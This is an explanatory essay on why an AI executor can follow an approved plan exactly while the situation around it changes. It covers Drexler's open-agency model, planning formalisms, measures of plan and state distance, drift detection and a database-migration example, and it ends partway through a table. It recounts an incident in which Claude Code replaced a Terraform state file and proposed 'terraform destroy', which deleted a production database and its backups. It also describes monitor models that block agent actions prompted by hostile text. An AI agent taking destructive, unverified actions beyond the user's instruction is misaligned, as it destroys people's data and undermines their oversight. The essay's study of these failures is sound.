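# Staying close to an approved plan and staying close to the situation in which it was approved

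## How a plan is approved and then carried out by someone else

Often one party draws up a plan, another approves it, and a third carries it out, sometimes days later. Companies and public bodies have long worked this way, and developers now use the same arrangement with AI systems. One weakness is that whoever carries out the plan can follow it exactly and still do something the approver would have refused. Suppose a manager approves a plan to clear a storeroom and send everything in it to the dump. The next day a colleague moves the company's archive into the room, and the day after that a removal crew arrives and clears it. The crew followed the plan exactly as approved, but the manager approved it before the archive was in the room.

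The planner produces the plan. The approver is the person or system that judges the plan and permits its execution. The executor is the system that carries out the plan but did not approve it. One system can hold two of these roles. For example, an AI model often executes a plan it wrote, and it still counts as an executor as long as someone else approved the plan.

### Why separate the roles in an AI system

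*The Open Agency Model*, a short paper by Eric Drexler from February 2023, argues for dividing the planning and the action of powerful AI among separate systems. In an "open agency", people supply the goal as a prompt, and several generative models (systems that produce text or other output on request) each propose plans. Most of the proposals are discarded, and other models criticise and compare the rest to help someone choose. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan a step at a time, under a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors watch the results and guide revisions. Drexler was arguing against a picture that had long dominated discussion of AI risk, in which a single agent holds its own goals, forms its plans internally and then acts on them. People trying to control such an agent may be unable to read its plans, and it may be deceiving them.

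Drexler expected this to help with safety. A plan that passes from one component to another has to exist outside the model that wrote it, in a form that something else can interpret, and an approver can reject a plan that is poorly explained. A task with a deadline and a budget gives an agent less reason to gather power than an open-ended goal does. Mistakes should also do less damage. *Role Architectures*, which followed in March 2023, considers language models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious errors, and proposes limiting the stakes of any single proposal, evaluation or action.

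Drexler conceded that a unitary agent may be perfectly good at driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions come fast. The open agency he proposed is better suited to long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. These projects also leave the most time for the world to change between a plan's approval and its last step.

*Role Architectures* has AI systems evaluate and explain the options but reserves the choice for humans. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps that division. Some readers of the original post worried that so many human decisions would make an open agency too slow, and others replied that an AI model could do the evaluating. The approver may therefore be a person, a model, or a person relying heavily on a model. Another critic thought Drexler's contrast was overdrawn, since any advanced AI system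 will probably have several components, and wanted a proper technical comparison drawing on control theory, game theory and other fields.

The three roles here follow Drexler's version. A separate draft by davidad, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, has a similar name. Both texts appeared on LessWrong, whose index page *Open Agency Architecture* dates davidad's draft to 20 December 2022, two months before Drexler's post. In March 2024 davidad marked the draft as largely outdated by a later programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*.

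The model describes roles and relationships, and Drexler warned that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". An executor may be as capable as the planner and still carry out a plan that no longer makes sense, perhaps because it does not know what the approver was counting on.

A single agent that plans on Monday and acts on Wednesday can consult its own reasons when it meets new facts. The drawback of separating the roles is that the executor meets the new facts while the approver has the reasons, and by then the approver may be attending to something else. Drexler's proposal answers this in outline. Monitoring leads to revision, and *Role Architectures* calls for plans to proceed in increments and stay open to review. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further and says that the problem of AI systems resisting correction does not arise when plans include plans for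 their own revision. None of the three texts gives a rule for which changes in circumstances should send a plan back to its approver.

Programmers already work with a small version of the three roles in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in "plan mode" the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but cannot edit the source code until the user approves, except in sessions where the user can switch off permission checks. When approving the plan, the user also chooses how closely to supervise the work, for example by reviewing each edit or by switching to "auto mode". In auto mode, the agent works without routine prompts, and a second model checks actions before they run, blocking those that go beyond the user's request, target infrastructure it does not recognise, or seem to stem from hostile text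 the agent has read. An optional setting lets the user clear the planning context when approving the plan, so that the agent starts work without the discussion that produced the plan.

Other companies offer similar features. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends a plan mode for Codex, in which the agent gathers context and asks questions before it starts to build. xAI lets its agent edit only the plan file until the user approves the plan, though it warns that shell commands can still write to disk.

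Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* advises engineers to revise a plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could implement it from the text alone. They then save the approved version as a file to compare with the finished code during a later review. The lesson's sample plan lists the files to change, the order of work and the tests. It also includes one fact about the surrounding system, which is that an existing service accepts only 50 requests a second, so the new feature must store some answers for reuse. If the work departs from the plan, the engineer updates the plan file in the same commit, but the lesson includes no similar step for when the rate limit changes.

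### What a plan is, and the world it assumes

Automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how a machine can work out a course of action, has precise terms for this. *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, Nau's 2025 lecture slides, defines a *state* as a collection of facts describing how things stand at one moment, such as that a robot is at a particular loading dock and is carrying nothing. An *action* is something the executor can do. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the executor can perform it, and its *effects* are the facts it changes. All other facts stay the same. A *goal* is a set of facts that should hold at the end, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions.

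In symbols, γ(s, a) is the state that results from performing action a in state s, and it is undefined if the preconditions of a do not hold in s. A plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that starts in state s₀ leads to s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), then to s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), and so on to a final state, γ(s₀, π). The plan is a solution if every action can run in its turn and γ(s₀, π) satisfies the goal. Whether a plan is a solution therefore depends on s₀. If the executor begins from a different state, the same actions may lead to a different final state or stop partway.

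An executor can run a plan with few checks. The simplest procedure performs the actions in order and stops if the next action's preconditions are not met. It does not test whether the plan reached its goal, and Nau adds that test as an extra line in the program.

For a long time planning researchers could mostly ignore the dependence on s₀, because they assumed that the world would still be in s₀ when the executor started work. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, described this "static" assumption as holding that the world doesn't change during planning or between planning and execution, and that during execution only the plan's own actions change it. Researchers usually also assumed that the planner knows every relevant fact, that each action has a definite outcome, and that a goal is either met or not met. Veloso and colleagues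 noted that most real environments violate these assumptions. By then researchers had done a good deal of work on uncertain outcomes and incomplete knowledge, but less on worlds that change by themselves. Yet planning a holiday or a large military operation can take hours or days, and the facts may change before the planners have finished.

People still make this assumption because it makes planning far simpler. Nau considers the resulting errors acceptable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. That seems right for a robot that may have to fetch a parcel twice, but it is much less reassuring when one of the actions cannot be undone.

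Nau also lists things that can upset a plan, using a delivery robot as the example. The robot's gripper may slip on a doorknob, or a navigation error may take it to the wrong room. Someone may put the wrong object on the robot, so it can no longer pick up the right one, or put the right object on it, so it no longer needs to pick that object up.

A planner's goal is usually narrower than what an approver cares about. In the formal sense, a goal describes only the final state, but an approver may also rely on what happens along the way, such as how much money the executor spends. An *approved property* is something the approver relied on being true of the plan's execution, whether that is reaching the goal, losing no data or staying under a certain cost. Approvers do not always write these properties down, and a yes conveys very little about them. Even picking one plan out of a thousand conveys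 at most about ten bits of information (log₂ 1000 ≈ 10). An executor that has only the plan and the permission has to guess what else the approver relied on.

### A data migration

Suppose a company wants to move an application from an old database to a new one. On Monday, the approver permits an AI executor to carry out four steps.

| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Copy all records from the old store to the new one | Both stores are running and the new one has room | The new store holds every record that the old store held at the time of copying |
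| 2. Check the copy | Step 1 is complete | The executor knows whether the copy matched; neither store changes |
| 3. Switch the application over | The check in step 2 succeeded | The application runs on the new store |
| 4. Delete the old store | The application no longer runs on the old store | The old store and everything in it are gone |

The three approved properties are that the application ends up running on the new store, no record in either store is lost, and the cost stays under $500. The first is a goal in the planner's sense. The cost limit applies to the whole run, since every step may add to the bill. The property about records covers every record the two stores hold while the plan is running, including any that arrive after Monday.

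The executor copies the records and confirms that the copy matches. On Wednesday, between steps 2 and 3, another team writes a batch of records to the old store. The team has no particular reason to hold back, because the application still runs there.

Steps 3 and 4 remain, worded exactly as the approver read them on Monday. Unlike the two interruptions that other people cause Nau's robot, Wednesday's write makes neither step impossible or unnecessary. The executor can still perform both, but step 4 would now destroy records that exist nowhere else. Some real tools might intervene here. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode blocks production migrations and mass deletion on cloud storage by default. This example assumes that the approver's permission covers all four steps and that no such safeguard stops them.

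*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) represents a change of this sort as a move from one problem, ⟨I, G⟩, to another, ⟨I′, G′⟩, where I is the initial state and G is the goal. It then examines how a planner should find a plan for the new problem. In the migration, the goal is the same but the initial state has changed, and the executor still has the old plan.

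We can therefore compare Wednesday with Monday in two ways. *Plan closeness* is how little the plan being executed differs from the plan that the approver approved, and on Wednesday the two are identical. *Situational closeness* is how little the present situation differs, in ways that matter to the plan, from the situation in which the approver gave permission. "Situation" here includes the facts of the world, how actions work in it, the other actors, and the rules and aims in force. Both phrases are descriptive labels, not established terms. The closest established term to plan closeness is plan stability, which Talamadupula and colleagues treat as keeping the difference between an original plan and its replacement small. Situational closeness is related to plan validity, which concerns whether a plan still works from the present state, and to stale approval, which is a permission whose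 supporting facts have changed since the approver gave it.

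## Measuring change in the plan and change in the situation

Researchers in automated planning have several ways to measure the distance between two plans. Their nearest tool for measuring the distance between two situations is one they use for a slightly different purpose. In both cases, a score of zero means the closest possible match.

### Distance between two plans

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared two ways of replacing a plan that no longer suits its circumstances, and they needed a number for how much the new plan differed from the old one. They counted the actions that the new plan leaves out and added the actions that it brings in. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, write this as

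D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

where π is the old plan and π′ is the new one. The first term counts the missing actions and the second counts the extra ones. Repeats matter, so if the old plan makes three backups and the new plan makes one, two actions are missing. Order does not matter.

Ignoring order is a serious gap, because the same actions in a different order can have a very different result. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, closed it by borrowing from "diff", the program that lists the changes between two versions of a file. Diff finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of items that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. Patrón and Birch count the actions that fall outside this list and divide by the total number of actions in the two plans:

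D̂(π₁, π₂) = (missing + extra) / (n₁ + n₂)

The distance lies between 0 and 1. The paper's example compares the plan A B C D with the plan Y A C Z. The longest common subsequence is A C, which leaves B and D missing and Y and Z extra, so the distance is 4/8 = 0.5.

The table shows both measures for that pair, for a two-step plan in reverse order, and for the data migration, whose four steps are copy, check, switch and delete.

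| Approved plan | Executed plan | Missing plus extra actions | Order-sensitive distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A B C D | Y A C Z | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| A B | B A | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Copy, check, switch, delete | Copy, check, switch, *copy late records*, delete | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Copy, check, switch, delete | Copy, check, delete, switch | 0 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Copy, check, switch, delete | Copy, check, switch, delete | 0 | 0 |

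If the executor tries to delete before it switches, the application is still running on the old store, so the precondition for deleting fails and the plan stops partway. The simple count still gives this plan a perfect score.

Neither measure distinguishes a helpful change from a harmful one. The extra step in the table would rescue the records that arrived on Wednesday. An extra step that wiped the company's backups would also score 1/9. Dividing by length causes another problem, because the same step counts for less in a longer plan. Adding the step that wipes the backups to a plan of 400 actions gives a distance of only 1/801.

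What to count also depends on who will use the number. Talamadupula and colleagues had their planner minimise only the number of dropped actions, reasoning that other agents may have built their own plans around those actions. Added actions don't raise that count. This may suit a colleague who only needs to know which promised steps will still happen, but an approver would also want to know about an added step that, for example, wipes the backups.

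Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, object that counting whole actions is crude in another way. Sending a different truck down the same road counts as just as large a change as sending a water bus. They prefer the normalised compression distance, which Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, had introduced for plans. It is a practical approximation to a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text, which no computer can calculate in general. If C(x) is the size of text x after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

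NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

The score is close to 0 when y mostly repeats x, because y then adds little to the compressed size, and close to 1 when the texts have nothing in common. Across 30 benchmark problems, Goldman and colleagues found that the action count varied much more than the compression distance did.

The compression distance handles the trucks well, but it could mislead an approver, because it treats "delete the old store" and "delete the new store" as nearly the same text when they differ by only one word. Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, raises the opposite concern, that plans can be worded differently and mean the same thing. Bryce's measure compares the landmarks each plan satisfies. A landmark is a condition that every successful plan must meet at some point, sometimes in one of several ways.

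All of these functions take two plans as inputs, and none takes the present state of the world. An unchanged plan therefore scores zero against the approved one (or nearly zero, with a real compressor), however long ago it was approved.

Some other measures do bring in the world, at least as the planner expects it to be. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) allows a comparison of the states that an agent passes through. In one of its examples, two plans share no actions, which gives a distance of 1, but they lead through similar states, which gives 13/18 or 0.5 depending on the formula. Patrón and Birch's full measure, plan proximity, also includes the state in which each plan should end:

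PP(π₁, π₂) = 1 − α·D̂(π₁, π₂) − (1 − α)·D̂ₛ(G₁, G₂)

Here G₁ and G₂ are the expected end states, D̂ₛ is the distance between them, and α sets the balance between plans and outcomes, with 0.5 as the default. A score of 1 means the plans and their outcomes are the same.

If the planner predicts both end states from the same starting point, an unchanged plan still gets a perfect score. Someone could instead predict one end state from Monday's facts and the other from Wednesday's, but in the migration even that may not help. Neither store holds the late batch at the end of either prediction, because under Monday's facts nobody ever wrote it and under Wednesday's facts step 4 destroyed it. Unless the description of the state includes which records once existed, the two end states are identical and the plan scores a perfect 1 even though it loses data.

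### Distance between two situations

To compare end states, Patrón and Birch list all the facts that could be true in the domain and write a 1 for each true fact and a 0 for each false one. The Hamming distance between two states is the number of positions at which their lists differ. With m facts in the list,

D̂ₛ(s₁, s₂) = (number of facts that differ) / m

Here, this serves as a test of whether an approval is still good, with s₁ as the situation at approval and s₂ as the situation at execution. Patrón and Birch proposed it for a different purpose.

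In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of count to compare the state before a plan runs with the state after it. They look for plans that reach the goal and change little else. In their example, a truck at location C has to deliver two packages. Two plans do this in the same number of actions, but one leaves the truck at A and the other returns it to C. The count is 6 for the first plan and 4 for the second.

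Those scores are twice the number of moved objects, three and two, because each move changes two facts. For example, the truck is no longer at C, and it is now at A. If the list had a single entry for each object's location, the scores would be 3 and 2. The count therefore depends partly on how someone chose to write the facts down. It can also miss the size of a change. If the list has one entry for the price of storage, a one-cent rise and a tenfold rise both count as one difference.

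A larger difficulty is that most facts have nothing to do with the plan. Suppose a list of 1,000 facts describes the company's computers. On Wednesday the late batch changes one of these facts. The distance from Monday is only 0.001, but the plan will destroy the records. Suppose instead that the other team never writes the batch, and 300 staff laptops receive a routine update overnight. The distance is 0.3, even though the migration is as safe as it was on Monday. An approver who relied on this distance would worry more about the laptop updates than about the late batch.

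Since situational closeness covers only differences that matter to the plan, a natural fix is to weight each fact and give facts like the state of the laptops a weight of zero. Choosing the weights requires an analysis of the plan itself, and even good weights can fail when changes interact. Suppose a nightly backup copies everything in the old store. If a late batch of records arrives there, it can be recovered from the backup, and turning off the backup does no harm as long as nobody writes to the store. If both happen, the late records are lost. Each change alone deserves a weight of about zero, so adding the weights would miss the loss. *NovGrid* (2022), a test environment for agents that face unexpected changes, takes a more promising approach and sorts changes partly by how they affect a task's solutions.

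### Slow drift

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if it is used to compare the wrong two moments. Suppose that the migration would cost $450 on the day of approval and that rising storage prices add $4 a day. A monitor that raises an alarm when the cost is at least $10 higher than the previous day's would never raise one, even though by day 13 the migration would cost $502, over the approver's $500 limit. With the same threshold, a monitor that compared each day's cost with the cost on the day of approval would raise an alarm on day 3.

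Even if the distance from one day to the next stays below a threshold θ, the distance from the day of approval can grow to almost θ times the number of days. Checking more often makes this worse unless θ shrinks too, because each check then covers a smaller change.

Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems face a similar choice. The data a model receives can gradually stop resembling the data it learned from, which engineers call concept drift. To detect it, they compare recent data with a reference sample. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which deals with drift in large e-commerce operations, compares each period with the one just before it and also with a fixed period from before the drift began. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a related trade-off in sample size, where small samples are better for detecting sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while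 large samples may miss rapid ones.

A fixed reference is the better choice for an approval, but it also misses some changes. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) constructs changes that detectors of this type cannot find, and shows that these changes depend on which periods the detector compares, not on the distance measure. A detector that compares each week with the week before misses a pattern that repeats every week, because both weeks contain the same mixture of days. A detector with a fixed reference misses a repeating pattern if the pattern's average matches the average of the reference period. An approver who compares two snapshots can miss changes in a similar way. If the old store failed on Tuesday and was working again by Wednesday, the snapshots match, although the failure may have interrupted the copying.

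Comparing the current situation with the one at approval also requires a record of the earlier one. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) observes that recognising something as new takes experience, ground truth or memory to compare it with. A saved plan file of the kind Anthropic recommends preserves the steps, but it may preserve very little about the surrounding situation. Whoever keeps the record also has to leave it unchanged at routine checks, since a baseline updated every day shows only what has changed since the day before.

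Plans can drift in the same way. Patrón and Birch state that plan proximity makes the set of plans a metric space, in which the direct distance between two points can never exceed the length of a route through a third. Their plan difference breaks this rule. The distance from the plan A to the plan A B is 1/3, and the distance from A B to B is also 1/3, but the direct distance from A to B is 1. An approver who looked at the two edits separately would see two modest changes, even though nothing of the original plan would be left. The simple count of missing and extra actions obeys the rule (1 + 1 = 2), but it must also be measured from the approved plan to show the full change.

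### Five kinds of change

A list of facts about the two databases covers only part of what can change around the migration. In all the examples below, the text of the plan stays the same.

| What changes | Example | Does a count of changed facts about the two stores register it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Another team writes records to the old store | Yes |
| How actions work | A software update makes the delete command erase backups as well | No |
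| Other actors | Another team schedules a job that will write to the old store every night | Not until the job runs |
| Rules or aims | A new law obliges the company to keep the old store for a year | No |
| What people know | An engineer finds that the old store has always held a table missing from Monday's inventory | Only when someone corrects the list of facts |

This is a working classification, and researchers have used others. Fox and colleagues mention two sources of trouble for a plan, an unexpected state of the world and a change of goals. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) presents an eight-level hierarchy: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. Its goals belong to other agents, so the hierarchy has no obvious place for a company that changed its own mind about the migration.

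A change in how actions work is easy to state formally. *NovelGym* (2024), another test environment for agents, says that the dynamics have changed if τ(s, a) ≠ τ′(s, a) for some state s and action a, where τ gives the result of an action before the change and τ′ gives the result after it. In other words, the same action in the same state now has a different result. *NovGrid* distinguishes changes in an action's preconditions from changes in its effects. Either can happen while every fact about the two stores stays the same, so the Hamming distance is zero. One could add a fact for the version of the delete command, but only after realising that the version might matter.

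Other actors belong in a separate category because their intentions can change before any fact about the stores does. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) notes that other agents' actions, like outside events, can remove the preconditions a plan relies on. Once the other team's nightly job has run, its effects are facts about the stores. Before then, the only sign of trouble is in the team's schedule, which a monitor watching the databases would not normally read.

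Changes in rules and aims are the hardest to measure. Goldman and colleagues left changes of goal out of their plan-repair system partly because they had no good metric for the size of such a change. Such a metric is hard to imagine, since the length of a change doesn't show how much it affects the plan. A legal duty to keep the old store for a year adds one sentence to the rules and makes step 4 unacceptable, while a long revision of the company's data policy might not affect the migration.

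The engineer's discovery is different because the world has not changed since Monday. Logicians distinguish the two cases. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992, in a volume edited by Peter Gärdenfors) separates *update*, which adjusts a body of knowledge to match a world that has changed, from *revision*, which takes in new information about a world that has not. Raising an employee's salary in a database after a pay rise is an update, while correcting a mistyped salary is a revision.

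The distinction affects what else one should believe. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, describes a person outside two rooms who believes that the lights are either both on or both off. Each light comes on when something moves in its room. The person can learn in two ways that the light in room B is on. If nobody has entered either room and a camera shows that the light is on, the person should conclude that the light in room A is on too. If the person instead sees a robot go into room B, the light there must now be on, but the person learns nothing about room A.

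Suppose the executor in the migration finds records in the old store that the new store lacks. If the records arrived on Wednesday, Monday's copy is still good and only the new records need attention. If they were there all along, the check in step 2 passed when it should have failed, and everything that relied on that check is in doubt.

There is a reasonable case for counting the engineer's discovery as a change of situation. The approver judged the situation as Monday's inventory described it, and that description has turned out to be wrong. The danger is also the same as if the situation had changed, since step 4 will destroy records that the approver meant to keep. Bonanno gives some support by arguing that the two kinds of belief change are closer than people usually suppose. In Bonanno's formal account, they differ only in two properties, which revision has in a stronger form.

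The case against calling the engineer's discovery a change in the situation seems stronger. The discovery left the facts, the actions, the other actors and the rules as they were. Calling it a change would also suggest that the approval was sound on Monday and became unsound later, when it rested on a mistake from the start. The company would then look for the fault in what happened between Monday and Wednesday instead of in how it drew up the inventory. So situational closeness and plan closeness can both be perfect while the approver has good reason to withdraw the permission.

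An executor will often have trouble telling whether the situation has changed since the plan was approved or whether only the description of it has been corrected. In practice, the distance between two situations is measured by comparing their descriptions, and a correction looks the same as a real change. Databases can record both when a fact became true and when someone entered it. An executor with access to both dates could tell whether a fact became true after approval or was already true then and was discovered later.

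## Why an unchanged plan can lose an approved property

The data migration is one instance of a general argument, which has three premises.

1. An approver judges a plan in a situation.
2. Many approved properties depend on facts outside the plan.
3. Those facts can change while the plan stays the same.

So a plan distance of zero does not guarantee that an approved property still holds. This conclusion is weak, since a single counterexample is enough to establish it and unchanged plans often keep their approved properties.

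The migration is such a case. Suppose that the old store holds 10,000 records on Monday and the other team adds 200 on Wednesday.

| Moment | Old store | New store | Application runs on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before step 1 (copy) | 10,000 | 0 | Old store |
| After step 2 (check) | 10,000 | 10,000 | Old store |
| After the late batch | 10,200 | 10,000 | Old store |
| After step 3 (switch) | 10,200 | 10,000 | New store |
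| After step 4 (delete) | Gone | 10,000 | New store |

Nothing stops the executor. The application ends up on the new store, as the goal required, but 200 records no longer exist.

*Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) formalises a sense of validity in which steps 3 and 4 are still a valid plan on Wednesday, since both can run and they reach the goal. One could object that the planner had the wrong goal, because the remaining steps would have failed this test if the goal had also required the new store to hold every record. That is a good reason to write approved properties into the goal. But the plan would then have been valid on Monday and invalid on Wednesday although it had not changed, which is what the argument concludes.

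### Approvals that cover more than one situation

Fritz and McIlraith define both validity and optimality relative to a situation, in line with the first premise. An approver can still approve a plan for a whole set of situations, and the plan then keeps its approved property when the situation changes within that set. Such a plan can be robust, meaning that a single sequence of actions works across the set, or contingent, meaning that it has branches, so that the executor does one thing if it finds late records and another if it doesn't.

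This is the best objection to the argument, and it narrows the argument's scope. If the approved migration plan had included an instruction to compare the two stores again just before the switch and copy anything missing, the executor would have saved Wednesday's batch without departing from the plan. But it would still have lost any record that arrived between the second copy and the switch, and the instruction would not have helped if a new law had forbidden the deletion.

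A plan cannot realistically cover every possibility, and *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) starts from this premise. Researchers once proposed "universal plans", which work out in advance what to do in every situation, but Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Policy Execution*, consider them infeasible because the work grows exponentially with the number of features in the domain. Thirty yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion situations. Planners therefore tend to leave out unlikely outcomes. Fritz and McIlraith observe that even an executor with a plan for several outcomes often ends up in a state the plan did not cover.

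An approval may cover a range of situations, but someone has to know the limits of that range. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the system that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 has a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the active unit shut down. The backup unit, running identical software, had just failed for the same reason.

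The routine produced useful results only before lift-off, so the rocket no longer needed it by then. It still ran during the flight because of a requirement that applied to Ariane 4 but not to Ariane 5. The board presumed that engineers had kept the routine because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The software's specification did not state its operating range. The board wanted such a statement to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and thought it would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. People reviewed the unchanged software again during the new rocket's long development programme, but they did so without the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the parties had agreed to leave out of the system's requirements. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) quotes the board's conclusion that extensive reviews and tests had not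 included adequate analysis of the system.

### Properties of the text and properties of the execution

The philosophical distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties helps to sort approved properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) explains that a thing has its *intrinsic* properties purely because of how it is, and its *extrinsic* properties partly because of how it interacts with the world. Mass, for example, is intrinsic, whereas weight is extrinsic. The philosopher David Lewis's test is that perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in their extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ.

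Wednesday's migration plan is a perfect duplicate of Monday's, so it has the same steps, in the same order, with the same wording. "Loses no records" fails Lewis's test because it was true of the plan in Monday's surroundings but is false in Wednesday's.

The philosopher Peter Geach used the term "mere Cambridge change" for cases in which something new becomes true of a thing that has not itself changed. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow through a change in him. The migration plan became destructive in the same way, through a change in its situation. Comparing the plan with the approved text would not show this, because the text is the same.

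An unchanged plan can lose only the properties that relate it to something outside itself. Some relations hold entirely within a thing, such as having legs longer than one's arms, so according to the encyclopedia it is a mistake to use "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic", as many writers do. In a plan, "the check comes before the deletion" relates two steps to each other, and it stays true for as long as the text stays the same.

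Some approved properties look intrinsic to a plan's text, but a change in a tool can make them fail when the plan runs. Suppose the approver relies on the fact that the plan never calls the company's payment tool. Anyone can confirm this by reading the steps, and no event elsewhere can add a call to the text. But the approver presumably wanted the executor not to spend money. If an update makes the storage tool buy extra space automatically whenever it runs short, step 1 of the migration may make a payment although no step mentions one. Approvers rely on what will happen when the plan runs, so checking the text is enough only if the tools still do what they did at approval.

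The effect of a command can depend on something outside it, as a recent accident shows. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev describes how Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the live database of the DataTalks.Club course platform in February 2026. Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and lists what it manages in a "state file". That file was on an old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of systems that already existed. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and, while it worked, copied the state file from the old computer. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. Grigorev thought this was logical and did not stop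 it.

With the newer state file in place, the command should have removed the duplicates. Because the older file was there instead, the same command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the automated backups. Amazon restored the database from a hidden snapshot about a day later.

The agent had switched from deleting resources individually to deleting them all with one command, so the plan had changed. The file had also changed before Grigorev let the command run, so his permission rested on a mistake from the start. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards, and Grigorev largely agrees. Still, the accident shows that an approver may read a command carefully and not know what it will delete.

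An approver may depend on facts about the alternatives to a plan. Fritz and McIlraith give the example of an agent that has to buy goods at one of two markets. Suppose travelling to Market 1 costs $10 and goods there cost $5 each, while travelling to Market 2 costs $30 and goods there cost $4 each. For ten items, Market 1 is cheaper, at $60 against $70. If the order grows to 30 items, Market 2 is cheaper, at $150 against $160. The plan to buy everything at Market 1 still works, but it no longer has the property that mattered to an approver who accepted it as the cheapest option. The same would happen if Market 2 cut its prices enough, even though the plan doesn't involve going there.

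Safety researchers have had a similar argument about whether safety belongs to a component or to the whole system. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that "safety is a system property, not a component property", since accidents often come from unintended interactions between parts. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar idea to AI models. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email that links to a malicious page, and the model writing the email has no access to that page. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and they accept that some content is harmful in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that intervening at the model level sometimes makes sense and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

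The reply's moderate position seems right for plans too. An approver can reject a plan on its text alone if, for example, it sends customers' passwords to a public website. Reading the text is a good way to find some faults, but the approver cannot use it to confirm a property that depends on the database, the tools or the law.

### How often changes matter, and whether someone can hold the facts still

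Facts can change while a plan stays the same, and the plan can then lose a property that the approver relied on. How often this happens is less obvious.

For their 2007 experiments on plan optimality, Fritz and McIlraith used planning problems in which an agent buys goods at various markets and delivers them to a depot. They found the best plan for each problem and then changed one fact at a time, either multiplying a number by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 or switching a fact between true and false. This produced 2,574 cases.

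| Result for the original plan | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still the best plan | 2,125 | 83% |
| Would still work, but no longer the best | 344 | 13% |
| No longer works | 105 | 4% |

In 545 cases, the change affected no fact that mattered to the comparison between plans. An approver who cared only about reaching the goal would have been let down in 4% of cases, and one who wanted the best plan in 17%. How quickly an approval becomes outdated therefore depends a good deal on which property the approver cared about.

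These percentages should not be applied to a company's computers, because the researchers changed only one fact at a time, in a simulation with a complete list of facts, and never changed the rules or how actions work. The experiment does support a modest reading of the argument. Most changes may well be harmless, and abandoning every plan whenever anything changed would waste a lot of effort.

Sometimes people can prevent the change. The company could make the old store read-only before step 1 and keep it that way until step 4, so that it would reject the other team's batch. As long as the store stays read-only, the copy stays complete and the unchanged plan loses no records.

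The drawback of this protection is that the application cannot save anything new to the old store in the meantime. The protection also covers only what the company controls. A read-only setting doesn't stop a software update from changing the delete command or a legislature from passing a law. The setting is also part of the situation, and an administrator could reverse it on Tuesday night. When the plan does keep its properties under a reservation, it does so because someone has deliberately maintained situational closeness.

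### The four combinations

The plan may be the same or changed, and so may the situation. Each of the four combinations can turn out well or badly.

| Plan | Situation | An example that goes well | An example that goes badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Same | The executor completes the migration on Monday, before anything changes | The approver had overlooked a fault in the plan, which loses records on Monday |
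| Same | Changed | Storage prices fall, so the same four steps cost $300 instead of $450 | The late batch arrives and the executor deletes it |
| Changed | Same | The executor adds a second check before deleting | The executor skips the check and deletes the old store after a faulty copy |
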